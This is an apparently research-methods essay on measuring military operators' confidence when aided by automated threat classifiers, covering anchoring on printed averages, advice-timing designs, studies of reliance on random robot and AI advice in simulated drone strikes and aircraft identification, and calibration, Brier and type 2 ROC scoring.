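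Warnings have had mixed results against anchoring. Bol and Hacker cite experiments by Epley and Gilovich in which payment and advance warning led people to adjust further from their starting point. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, however, researchers explained anchoring to participants and asked them to resist it, and anchoring still appeared on 14 of 18 questions. It may matter whether people thought of the starting number themselves or someone else supplied it. The researcher supplies a printed average, so a note telling operators to ignore it may not help.

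The same study tried four ways of scoring how susceptible each person was to anchoring, and none was reliable. A researcher therefore cannot count on a short pre-test to show how much to correct each operator's ratings.

Showing operators a number can change their decisions as well as their confidence. In one experiment reported in *Heuristic Vetoing*, people looked for a faint striped patch in a field of moving dots. They were accurate with no other information, but when they also saw a probability that the patch was present, supposedly determined by a previous viewer, every participant performed at chance level. Experiments with highly trained camouflage-breakers gave similar results. The probability described the image rather than the viewer's skill, so it was closer to an aid's output than to an average score. But an operator under time pressure who sees an average score of 80% beside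 a contact might mistake it for the chance that the contact is a threat.

Even without changing any decisions, an average on the scale can make ratings of single contacts less informative. Suppose an operator follows the aid and rates each decision by its record, until an 80% mark pulls the ratings halfway towards itself:

| | After an alarm (75 contacts) | After silence (125 contacts) | Average of all 200 ratings |
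|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 60% | 96% | 82.5% |
| Stated confidence without the mark | 60% | 96% | 82.5% |
| Stated confidence with the mark | 70% | 88% | 81.25% |

The mark shrinks the gap in ratings between the safer and riskier decisions from 36 points to 18. A researcher who checks only the average rating would miss this harm, because the average barely changes. The problem comes from comparing a single decision with an average over many, so such a reference is better placed beside a block estimate.

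### Overestimating a score and overrating a rank

Showing operators the average score can change what they think they have to judge. Someone who estimates 88% on a blank scale is judging their own score. On a scale that shows an average of 80%, the same estimate also implies that they are better than average. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, call believing that one's score is higher than it is overestimation, and believing that one ranks higher than one does overplacement. An operator can overestimate their score without overplacing themselves, and vice versa.

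On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both tendencies reverse. According to Moore and Healy, this happens because people start with an expectation of how a task will go, and doing it gives them imperfect information about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. Their estimates therefore stay too close to what they expected, especially their estimates of other people's scores.

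Suppose an operator expects everyone, themselves included, to be right 80% of the time, and everyone in fact gets the same score. After the task, the operator's estimate of their own score has moved halfway from 80% to the true score, and their estimate of the others' average has moved a quarter of the way.

| | Hard block | Easy block |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's share correct | 60% | 96% |
| Operator's estimate of own share correct | 70% | 88% |
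| Operator's estimate of others' share correct | 75% | 84% |

In the hard block, the operator overestimates their own score by 10 points but still believes it is 5 points below average. In the easy block, they underestimate their score by 8 points but believe it is 4 points above average. Both results can occur even if the operator is neither vain nor modest.

Psychologists call overconfidence on hard items and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues found part of this pattern with two sets of quiz questions, though they attributed the difference between the sets to how the setters had chosen the questions. In *When confidence and competence collide* (2017), more than half of the participants misjudged their performance. Those who got more wrong were more likely to overestimate it, and underconfidence grew as people got more right. Some of this is arithmetic,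 since a person with a perfect score cannot overestimate it. For a related reason, the paper includes no claim about which error is more common overall.

Moore and Healy's explanation requires that earlier expectations persist, and there is evidence that they do. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) found that people's confidence before a task strongly influenced their later confidence but did not predict whether they would succeed. Bol and Hacker describe a similar proposal by Scheck and Nelson for memory tests, in which people start by guessing that they will recall between 30% and 50% of the material. People who recalled more than half tended to be underconfident, and in some conditions those who recalled less than 30% were overconfident. Even if a scale has no printed references, operators may therefore anchor on their own earlier expectations, which the researcher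 cannot see.

Telling operators the true average replaces their guess about how other people scored. If an operator in the hard block who felt slightly worse than average learns that the average was 60%, but still estimates their own score at 70%, they now believe they are 10 points better than average. Their judgement of rank has become less accurate, even though the information was correct. An operator who instead lowers the estimate to 65% has smaller errors in both score and rank.

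Researchers who want to know how operators think they rank should ask separately, for example with "What percentage of operators got fewer decisions right than you?" *Skill and self-knowledge* used separate measures for misjudged rank and average confidence. The rank question should come at the end of the session, because it may prompt operators to compare themselves with others.

### Less overconfidence without more self-knowledge

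The amount of overconfidence a reference removes is a poor test of its value, even if, as Plous holds in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, no problem of judgement is more widespread or potentially more catastrophic than overconfidence. In an invented case that illustrates this, operator A is right 70% of the time and operator B 90%, so a truthful average reference is 80%. The reference moves each operator's stated confidence halfway towards 80%.

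| | Operator A | Operator B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Stated confidence, no reference | 88% | 92% | 90% |
| Overconfidence, no reference | 18 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Stated confidence, 80% reference | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Overconfidence, 80% reference | 14 points | −4 points | 5 points |

Mean overconfidence has halved. But the two operators' ratings now differ by only 2 points, down from 4, while their actual chances of being right differ by 20. Operator B was nearly right before and is now underconfident by 4 points. The average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, has fallen only from 10 points to 9.

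A false reference would make mean overconfidence look even better. If the designer printed an average of 70%, the same pull would produce ratings of 79% and 81%. Operator A would be overconfident by 9 points and operator B underconfident by 9, so mean overconfidence would be zero. But a supervisor would learn almost nothing from the ratings about which of them to choose for a difficult watch.

Better self-knowledge would change the two operators' ratings by different amounts. If A's rating fell to 74% while B's stayed at 92%, mean overconfidence would be 3 points and the ratings would be 18 points apart. Neither operator can learn from a single printed average which of them is weaker, so A has no reason to lower their rating more than B does. Bol and Hacker suggest showing students the actual scores of low, middle and high achievers instead of an invented group average. Doing the same for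 operators would give them a more realistic picture of the range, but they would still have to work out where they belong in it.

In a study meant to measure stated confidence, it is safer to leave the average off the scale. If operators in service would know the base rate, the instructions can state it. In training, where the aim is to improve operators' judgement, each operator's own results are likely to be more useful than an average.

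### Warning people that they cannot beat a rule

A stronger form of reference is a figure that people are told they probably cannot beat. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, tried this with a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. As Liang and colleagues describe the task, participants looked at three grades on a student's report card and decided whether the student had won honours. The rule was to answer "honours" for two or more A's and "no honours" otherwise. One group read that most people cannot do better than 70% and that those who try do much worse.

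Most participants departed from the rule anyway, and they scored lower than they would have by always following it. They departed from it more when they received feedback on their answers. Liang and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted the rule, thought they knew more about college grades than it captured, had too little training, or taken the warning as a challenge.

Participants who departed from the rule might have doubted their own answers and still wanted to try, so the results measure reliance on the rule rather than confidence. The departures also don't show that the warning had no effect, because people might have departed more often without it. For an operator study, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a discouraging reference point will make operators behave modestly.

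Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, later tested the idea that overconfidence makes people reluctant to use such aids. Participants judged from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. Liang and colleagues cite this work to suggest that people may be able to learn, with enough experience and feedback, that always using the equation is best.

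In their own experiments, Liang and colleagues told students that an aid was 70% accurate and let them find out how well they did without it. One experiment used mammograms, and others asked students to judge the direction of moving dots. On easier items, typical accuracy without the aid was about 95%, so the students did better by ignoring it. On harder items, typical accuracy was about 52%, and the aid outperformed all but one person. The students mostly ignored the aid on the easier items and relied on it on the harder ones. Further training and feedback increased their reliance, but also led them to experiment with the aid and check its recommendations.

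People can therefore use a stated accuracy figure sensibly when they can compare it with their own results on the same kind of item. The report-card task was less favourable because the best policy was to follow the rule every time, and people who suspected an exception were usually better off ignoring the suspicion. In the first two of Liang and colleagues' experiments, the aid signalled only one answer (cancer, or leftward motion), and the 70% was the share of those signals that were right. The corresponding figure in the 200-contact example is the 60% for alarms. An operator given the overall 82.5% instead would have too high a benchmark for deciding when to overrule an alarm.

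### A test of the two references

Researchers could test the references by randomly assigning operators to four groups. One group would see no reference, one would see only chance performance, one only average performance, and one both. The contacts, the aid and the confidence question would be the same for everyone. Each operator should be in only one group, because someone who has seen the average would still know it in the next block.

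The chance reference should state the decision rule that produces it. With 50 threats in 200 contacts, it could read "holding fire every time = 75%". Operators who also see "average = 80%" can tell that a typical participant scored only five points higher than someone who never fired. Seeing both numbers might lower confidence more than seeing either alone, and it might also make operators hold fire more often. The researcher therefore has to compare hits and false alarms between the groups before attributing a change in overconfidence to the ratings rather than to different firing decisions.

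The stated average has to vary between operators to separate the pull of the number from the effect of seeing any average at all. The averages can come from two real samples that worked on the same contacts, perhaps one of beginners who averaged 74% and another with more practice who averaged 86%. If operators who see the second figure give ratings 6 points higher than those who see the first, the pull is 6 divided by 12, or one half. Using invented averages would be dishonest, and soldiers who discovered the deception might distrust later studies. The real samples must be described accurately, so operators may give more weight to the one that resembles them.

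Drawing random groups of ten from a single pool of earlier participants would avoid this, because every group could be described in the same way. But the averages of such groups differ little. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, nearly all the averages will lie within 5 points of the pool's mean. If ratings vary between operators with a standard deviation of 12 points, it would take about 700 people to detect a half-point shift in ratings for each one-point difference in the average they are told.

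The analysis should compare the groups on mean overconfidence, the difference between ratings of right and wrong decisions, and how closely operators' average ratings follow the share of decisions they get right. If operators anchor on the stated average, both strong and weak operators should move their ratings towards it. If the reference improves self-knowledge, weak operators should lower their ratings while strong ones keep theirs, and ratings should follow real differences in skill more closely than in the group without a reference.

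With the same standard deviation of 12 points, a study with four groups of about 46 operators each would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of either reference on average ratings. Testing whether the two references together have an effect that neither has alone would take about four times as many people.

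## Asking before and after the aid gives its advice

The same question on the same scale can measure different things depending on when the operator answers it. Before the aid classifies the contact, the operator has only their own evidence. After an alarm, they also have the aid's evidence. Once the result of a shot appears, they know whether they were right.

### What each timing can separate

Asking once, after the aided decision, interrupts the operator least. It also shows whether operators know how good their final decisions are. But operators can give the same answer after using the aid very differently. Suppose two operators fire after an alarm and both rate their chance of being right at 87%. One put the chance of a threat at 60% before the alarm and raised it as far as the alarm justified. The other was already at 87% and ignored the alarm, which should have raised the estimate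 to 97%.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Guidance beside each face, supposedly from an AI or from other people, was right exactly half the time. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 only after they had seen the guidance and answered. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 67% for an earlier group without guidance, and their more confident answers were more often right.

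Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, because their answers matched it on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and only 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. However, people who ignored the guidance and were right 67% of the time would match it on about 27 faces where it was right and 13 where it was wrong. The guidance therefore seems to have added about four matches in each case. Asking participants for an answer before showing them the guidance would have tested this directly.

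Studies that collect two answers usually follow the judge-advisor procedure. In the version used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see an AI's prediction and explanation. To show they have read the explanation, they select the features it highlighted. They then predict again and rate their confidence again. The first answer shows what the participant could do alone, and the difference between the two answers shows the effect of the advice, provided nothing else changed in between. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that the first answer lets researchers compare final decisions with the best possible combination of the person's information and the aid's.

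A rating given after the operator knows the outcome does not measure confidence in the decision, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened (hindsight bias). An operator who has just learned that the target was an airliner may sincerely report having had doubts, but the rating cannot show whether those doubts existed before the outcome was known. It is mainly useful for comparison with an earlier rating, because the difference shows how far memory has shifted.

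Simulators can accidentally let hindsight affect ratings. If an explosion reveals what the target was but nothing appears after a hold decision, operators will know the result when they rate a decision to fire but not when they rate a decision to hold. Operators should give their rating before they see any sign of the outcome. Even then, results from earlier contacts can influence later ratings, so a study should report whether operators saw those results.

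### How far the rating should move

With ratings from before and after the advice, a researcher can compare the actual change with the change that the advice justified. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of a threat after advice = odds before advice × likelihood ratio of the advice

The aid in the example alarms for 90% of threats and 20% of non-threats, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. Silence has a ratio of 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. An operator who puts the chance of a threat at 60% has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. An alarm multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 6.75, a chance of 6.75/7.75, or 87%. Silence lowers them to about 0.19, a chance of 16%. Random advice is equally likely whether or not the contact is a threat, so its ratio is 1 and the operator should stay at 60%.

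| Chance of a threat before advice | After an alarm | After silence | After random advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 4% | 25% |
| 60% | 87% | 16% | 60% |
| 80% | 95% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 99% | 70% | 95% |

In the 60% row, an operator who is already at 60% should become surer after an alarm, even though only 60% of the aid's alarms are right. Both figures start from the base rate of 25%, or odds of 1/3, and each adds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Combining them counts the base rate once and includes both pieces of evidence, which gives odds of 1/3 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 6.75. An operator who averaged the two figures would stay at 60% and make no use of the evidence from the alarm.

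Like the cutoffs for firing, these figures depend on the assumption that the operator's evidence is independent of the aid's. If both work from the same blurred image, they may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

An operator who reverses a decision is not necessarily trusting the aid too much. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an operator who intended to fire should hold fire when the aid is silent, unless they had put the chance of a threat above 89% beforehand. A chance of 89% is odds of about 8 to 1, and the aid's silence reduces those odds to even.

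Subtracting confidence ratings can also mislead when the operator reverses a decision. The operator who goes from 60% to 16% now holds fire and should state 84% confidence in that decision. Subtracting the ratings gives a rise of 24 points, although the operator's estimate of the chance of a threat has dropped by 44. Researchers should convert both ratings into the chance of a threat before comparing them. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds then shows how much weight the operator gave the advice. Someone who moves from 60% to 75% after an alarm has doubled the odds from 1.5 to 3, which means they treated the alarm as less than half as strong as it was.

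When the advice is a number, researchers often divide how far a person's estimate moved by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts who saw an AI's estimates moved about halfway towards them, with an average of 0.51. They did so whether this made their own estimates better or worse. Moving halfway is right only if the two estimates deserve equal weight. An alarm gives no number to move towards, so the likelihood ratio is a better guide for the aid in the example.

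### Does a first answer change the second?

Giving a first answer may make an operator less responsive to the advice that follows. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, people saw two batches of evidence and then made an estimate. On trials where they also had to make a choice after the first batch, the second batch had less influence on the estimate, whether the evidence was numerical or visual. An operator who has declared a contact hostile may likewise give too little weight to the aid's silence, although an aid's advice may not work the same way as a second batch of evidence.

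People also change their first answer less often when they are more confident in it. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, people changed their minds after 12.0% of the first decisions they were more sure of and 20.5% of those they were less sure of. This could be sensible, since an operator who is 95% sure there is a threat should still think one likely if the aid stays silent, while an operator who is 80% sure should not.

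*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* provides a better test because the researchers raised participants' confidence without making them more accurate. The participants whose confidence rose most also had the largest drop in how often they changed their minds. However, the average rise in confidence was small, and the result is a correlation across only 28 people.

Answering first can also protect people from bad advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, with the help of a supposed AI. In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases, and the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence in the third. Some participants gave their judgement before seeing the AI's assessment and some afterwards. Across two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy,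 particularly among people who saw them before judging.

Asking people to decide before they see an aid's advice may lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that deciding first has reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations, but that experts who did so were less likely to use an AI's advice even when it was more accurate than they were. One study in that review found no difference in accuracy between deciding before and after seeing the advice.

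A study that asks operators to answer before they see the advice may therefore underestimate how closely they follow an aid whose classification is on the screen from the start. Researchers can check this by comparing operators who answer before and after the advice with others who answer only afterwards. If the two groups' final decisions differ, asking first has changed them. A third group could answer twice without any advice in between, which would show how much ratings change because people have thought again.

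### Random advice on simulated drone strikes

In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, the robot's advice carried no information. Over 12 trials, the robot agreed with each participant's first identification six times and disagreed six times, in a fixed order that did not depend on whether the participant was right. Participants rated their confidence in their identifications before and after the advice. The robot then repeated its opinion before they decided whether to launch, but they did not rate their confidence in that decision.

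In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with either a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 adults in the United States worked online with a virtual humanoid, a talking machine or a machine that answered in text.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications correct, all trials | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
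| Identifications kept after agreement | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final identifications correct after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Launch decisions reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Average first confidence, from 0 to 100 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Change in confidence, answer kept after agreement | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Change in confidence, answer kept after disagreement | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Change in confidence, answer reversed after disagreement | −0.5 | +4.0 |

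The robot's presence in the room had no detectable effect on identifications or launch decisions. In the second experiment, people reversed their identifications slightly more often after disagreeing with either of the two talking robots (67.9% and 68.9% of the time) than with the text-only one (65.1%). In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse identifications of allies than of enemies.

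UC Merced's news article *Study* (2024) reports that accuracy fell from about 70% for first choices to about 50% for final choices. The paper reports this fall only for trials where the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer, so accuracy can hardly have changed. If first answers were equally accurate on both kinds of trial, about 63% of all final answers in the first experiment were correct.

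The 41.3% in the second experiment is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If 65% of first answers were right and people reversed 67.3% of both right and wrong answers, about 45% of their final answers would be right. The share should be even higher, because Holbrook and colleagues found that people reversed wrong answers more readily. The figures would fit if at least 75% of first answers on the disagreement trials had been right, but it is unclear why accuracy would have been so high on those trials.

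The rise in confidence after agreement is easier to interpret. The robot was no more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one, so its agreement gave participants no reason to be more confident. Any rise was therefore unjustified, even though the numbers on the confidence scale were not percentages.

The robot's advice may not explain all of the change in confidence. No group answered twice without hearing from the robot, so part of the rise may have come from thinking again. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answers after disagreement had started with unusually high confidence, averaging 66 compared with 49 for those who reversed, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people give them a second time. Even so, a large difference remains when all the disagreement trials are combined. Average confidence fell by about 4 points after disagreement and rose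 by 16 after agreement.

The participants did not know that the advice was random, and they had reasons to take it seriously. The researchers introduced the robot as a partner that would give an independent assessment. The robot told participants that it could process such images but was fallible, and that the final decisions were theirs. It agreed with them on the practice trial, and they received no feedback afterwards on whether they or the robot had been right.

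Suppose a participant had a 72% chance of being right and believed that the robot was right 80% of the time. If the robot disagreed, the odds in favour of the participant's answer should fall from 2.57 to 2.57 × 0.20/0.80 = 0.64, or a 39% chance, so switching would be reasonable. With two possible answers and independent evidence, switching is better whenever the adviser is more likely to be right than the first answer was. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

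Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, but 12 trials offer little evidence for that inference. If the robot were right 80% of the time and a participant 72% of the time, they would agree on about 63% of trials. In about a quarter of 12-trial runs, they would agree on six trials or fewer.

The experiments therefore show how strongly people respond to an adviser they believe to be competent, and how much harm this does when the belief is wrong. This reading is supported by the finding that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more answers and gained more confidence when it agreed with them. The results do not show that people misjudge advice when they know how accurate it is. Testing that would require telling participants the adviser's true accuracy and comparing the shift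 in their confidence ratings with the shift that accuracy would justify.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Larger experiments have measured how often people change their answers after advice, but have not asked how confident they are. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They practiced on five aircraft with feedback, then identified ten more with some features obscured and either 7 or 10 seconds for each.

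After each answer, respondents received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, or learned that none was available, and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing both. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, so it was as uninformative as the robot's.

Respondents changed their first answer 23% of the time when they had a recommendation. This figure is not comparable with the 58% and 67% reversal rates in the drone experiments, because it includes recommendations that agreed with the first answer. A recommendation that is right only by chance contradicts the first answer about half the time. If respondents rarely changed an answer that the adviser supported, they changed about 46% of the answers it contradicted.

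Horowitz and Kahn measured self-confidence by how many of five practice aircraft a respondent identified correctly. Respondents who got none right changed their answers after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. But recommendations from well-tested human analysts led to changes about 24% of the time, regardless of practice score. Respondents with perfect scores changed their answers about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still undergoing testing.

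A practice score is a poor substitute for stated confidence. Two people who both get three aircraft right may have very different confidence about the next one. A single score also cannot show which of their ten later answers they doubted, or whether a recommendation made them more confident in an answer they kept. Using the score to measure confidence also confuses confidence with skill, because people who identify aircraft well should change fewer answers simply because more of their first answers are right.

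The practice scores were also close to chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers against the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. If the practice aircraft were equally difficult, chance alone would produce about four-fifths of the variation in scores. In one analysis, Horowitz and Kahn classed people with at least three correct answers as having high self-confidence, but someone guessing has an even chance of getting that many right.

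### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Those people had answered in 2022, so the groups differed in when they took part as well as in their training.

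Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The paper's main text gives rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, but its descriptive statistics give 14% and 23%. The ratio is similar in both pairs, but the rates themselves can't be safely compared with another study's until the discrepancy is explained.

Using the first pair of rates, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers see this as a sign that cadets' trust was better calibrated. However, both kinds of adviser were right equally often in this experiment, so cadets gained no accuracy from favouring the well-tested one, although paying attention to test records is sensible in general.

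On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the recommendation was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the recommendation was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and general attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which they call algorithm aversion. These rates may instead reflect how trials were counted. The analysis has 516 cadet trials, close to the 520 or so expected if 236 cadets each saw five easier aircraft and received AI advice on 44% of them. It therefore appears to include trials on which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Following advice was defined as switching answers, so a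 cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

Skill may explain part of the difference between cadets and the public. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and the public identified 52%. If everyone believed that the AI was right 80% of the time and that their own practice score was their chance of being right, the average cadet should give their first answer a 46% chance of being right after a disagreement. Switching to the AI's answer would then be only slightly better than staying. The average member of the public should give their first answer a 21% chance and switch.

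Cadets could therefore have changed fewer answers because they were better at recognising aircraft, even if they were no more resistant to bad advice. A difference remains in the statistical model after allowing for practice scores, but five trials measure skill too roughly to rule out that explanation. A confidence rating before each recommendation would help separate cadets who kept an answer because they were sure of it from those who doubted it and still ignored the advice.

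## Scoring stated confidence against the share correct

A researcher scores confidence ratings by comparing them with the share of decisions that were correct. In the example of 200 contacts, suppose the operator sees the aid's output but does not always follow it. The operator fires 60 times, holds fire 140 times, and gives a confidence rating of 85% after every decision.

| | Right | Wrong | Share correct | Stated confidence | Gap |
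|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 42 | 18 | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Hold fire | 132 | 8 | 94% | 85% | −9 points |
| All decisions | 174 | 26 | 87% | 85% | −2 points |

The gap is average stated confidence minus the share correct, so a positive gap means overconfidence. This operator is overconfident by 15 points on shots and underconfident by 9 points on holds. These errors nearly cancel because there are more than twice as many holds as shots, so the operator appears to have excellent self-knowledge, with underconfidence of only 2 points over all 200 decisions.

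A confidence rating given after a shot is about the 60 shots the operator fired, so it should not be compared with the hit rate in the signal-detection sense, which is 42 of 50 threats, or 84%. The hit rate leaves out the 18 wrongful shots and counts 8 threats that the operator never fired on. It is one point below the stated 85% by coincidence, and a researcher who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the operator was almost perfectly calibrated.

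Researchers can split the ratings by anything the operator knew when giving them, such as the decision itself or whether it agreed with the aid. Splitting them by whether the decision was right is a mistake, because the share correct is then 100% for the right decisions, which no rating can exceed, and 0% for the wrong ones. An operator who states 70% after every decision, and is right 70% of the time, would look underconfident by 30 points on the right decisions and overconfident by 70 on the wrong ones.

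*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* splits the gap between confidence and accuracy by whether the diagnosis was correct. The 69 residents were overconfident by 18 points on average, with a gap of +53 points on the cases they got wrong and −30 on those they got right. Only the 18-point average measures overconfidence, because the other two figures would have opposite signs even if the residents' confidence had matched their accuracy overall.

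### Drawing a calibration curve

A calibration curve compares an operator's stated confidence with how often the operator is right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe grouping the decisions by stated confidence and plotting the share correct in each group against the rating. If the operator is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

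An operator who always answers 85% produces a single point. Suppose a colleague makes the same 200 decisions but uses four different ratings.

| Colleague's stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 90% | 80 | 75 | 94% |
| 100% | 40 | 38 | 95% |

The colleague's curve is slightly above the diagonal at 60% and 90%, on it at 80% and below it at 100%. The chart should show the number of decisions behind each point, because the point at 60% is based on only 20.

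If operators answer with a slider, they may give dozens of different ratings. The analyst then has to group them, and the choice of groups can change the resulting curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 groups of equal width, and the three curves looked drastically different. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a warning that this freedom lets an analyst fudge the results, deliberately or not. The simplest protection is to use a scale with a few fixed steps, or to choose the groups before seeing the data.

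Dimitriadis and his co-authors propose letting an algorithm choose the groups. It starts with each rating in its own group. Wherever a group has a lower share correct than the group rated just below it, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until the share correct never falls as the ratings rise. If the colleague had been right 85% of the time at a rating of 80% and 75% of the time at 90%, the algorithm would have combined those ratings.

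Merging the shares makes the curve steadier, but it assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. An operator's repeated, high-confidence errors could break that assumption. Merging would then hide the drop in accuracy that the researcher needs to see, so it is worth plotting the unmerged shares as well.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score combines all the ratings into one number. It averages the same squared difference between stated confidence and outcome that the quadratic payment rule uses. Lower scores are better. For the operator who always states 85%, it is

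(174 × 0.15² + 26 × 0.85²) / 200 = 0.1135.

The score can be poor because the decisions were hard to get right, because the ratings were too high or too low, or because the ratings did not separate good decisions from bad. Fleming and Lau give a formula, due to Murphy, that separates these causes:

Brier score = base uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

- Base uncertainty is c(1 − c), where c is the overall share correct. Here it is 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.1131.
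- Calibration error is the squared difference between each rating and the share correct at that rating, averaged over all decisions.
- Discrimination is the squared difference between the share correct at each rating and the overall share correct, averaged in the same way.

Many papers call the second term "reliability" and the third "resolution". A high "reliability" term is therefore bad.

| Ratings given to the same 200 decisions | Base uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
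|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% every time | 0.1131 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.1135 |
| The colleague's four ratings | 0.1131 | 0.0013 | 0.0094 | 0.1050 |
| 70% after firing, 94% after holding | 0.1131 | 0.0000 | 0.0124 | 0.1007 |

Stating 70% after firing and 94% after holding lowers the score from 0.1135 to about 0.101. Nearly all of the improvement comes from discrimination. The formula groups decisions by rating, and all 200 have the same one, so the flat 85% has almost no calibration error even though it is 15 points too high for shots and 9 too low for holds. Calculating the calibration error separately for shots and holds gives an average of 0.0128, which is the original 0.0004 plus the 0.0124 of discrimination that the operator failed to achieve.

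Brier scores from different tasks are hard to compare because they include base uncertainty, which depends on how often people are right. An operator who is right half the time and states 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, far worse than any score in the table.

The split is also misleading when every rating is different. Each group then contains one decision, so its share correct is either 0% or 100%, and the operator appears to discriminate perfectly. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points this out and adds that if the ratings are grouped first, the split is exact only for the grouped ratings' Brier score. The original ratings generally have a slightly different score.

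### Telling good decisions from bad ones

Calibration requires only that an operator's ratings match the share correct on average. An operator who states 70% after each of the 60 shots and gets 18 wrong is perfectly calibrated on them, but a supervisor can't use the ratings to tell which 18 were wrong.

Fleming and Lau describe a hypothetical person with the opposite fault. She is right 60% of the time and rates every correct answer at 90% and every error at 80%. Her ratings average 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, yet anyone who knew this pattern could pick out all her errors. Her discrimination is already at its maximum under Fleming and Lau's formula, which uses the share correct at each rating and not the distance between ratings, although they write that it would be higher if her ratings were further apart.

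The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the confidence curve, which psychologists call the type 2 ROC curve. To draw it, the researcher takes each rating in turn as the dividing line between high and low confidence, then plots the share of right decisions rated at or above that line against the share of wrong ones. For the colleague, 65% of the right decisions and 27% of the wrong ones have a rating of 90% or more. With the line at 80%, the shares are 93% and 73%.

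The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings do not separate right from wrong, and 1 means they separate them completely. The colleague's ratings give an area of 0.71, and rating every decision at 85% gives 0.5.

Stating 70% after every shot and 94% after every hold gives an area of 0.73, the highest of the three. But it exceeds 0.5 only because holds are more often correct than shots. Among the shots alone, the area is 0.5 because every shot gets the same rating. If the ratings are supposed to help a supervisor find bad shots, the researcher has to calculate the area for shots separately.

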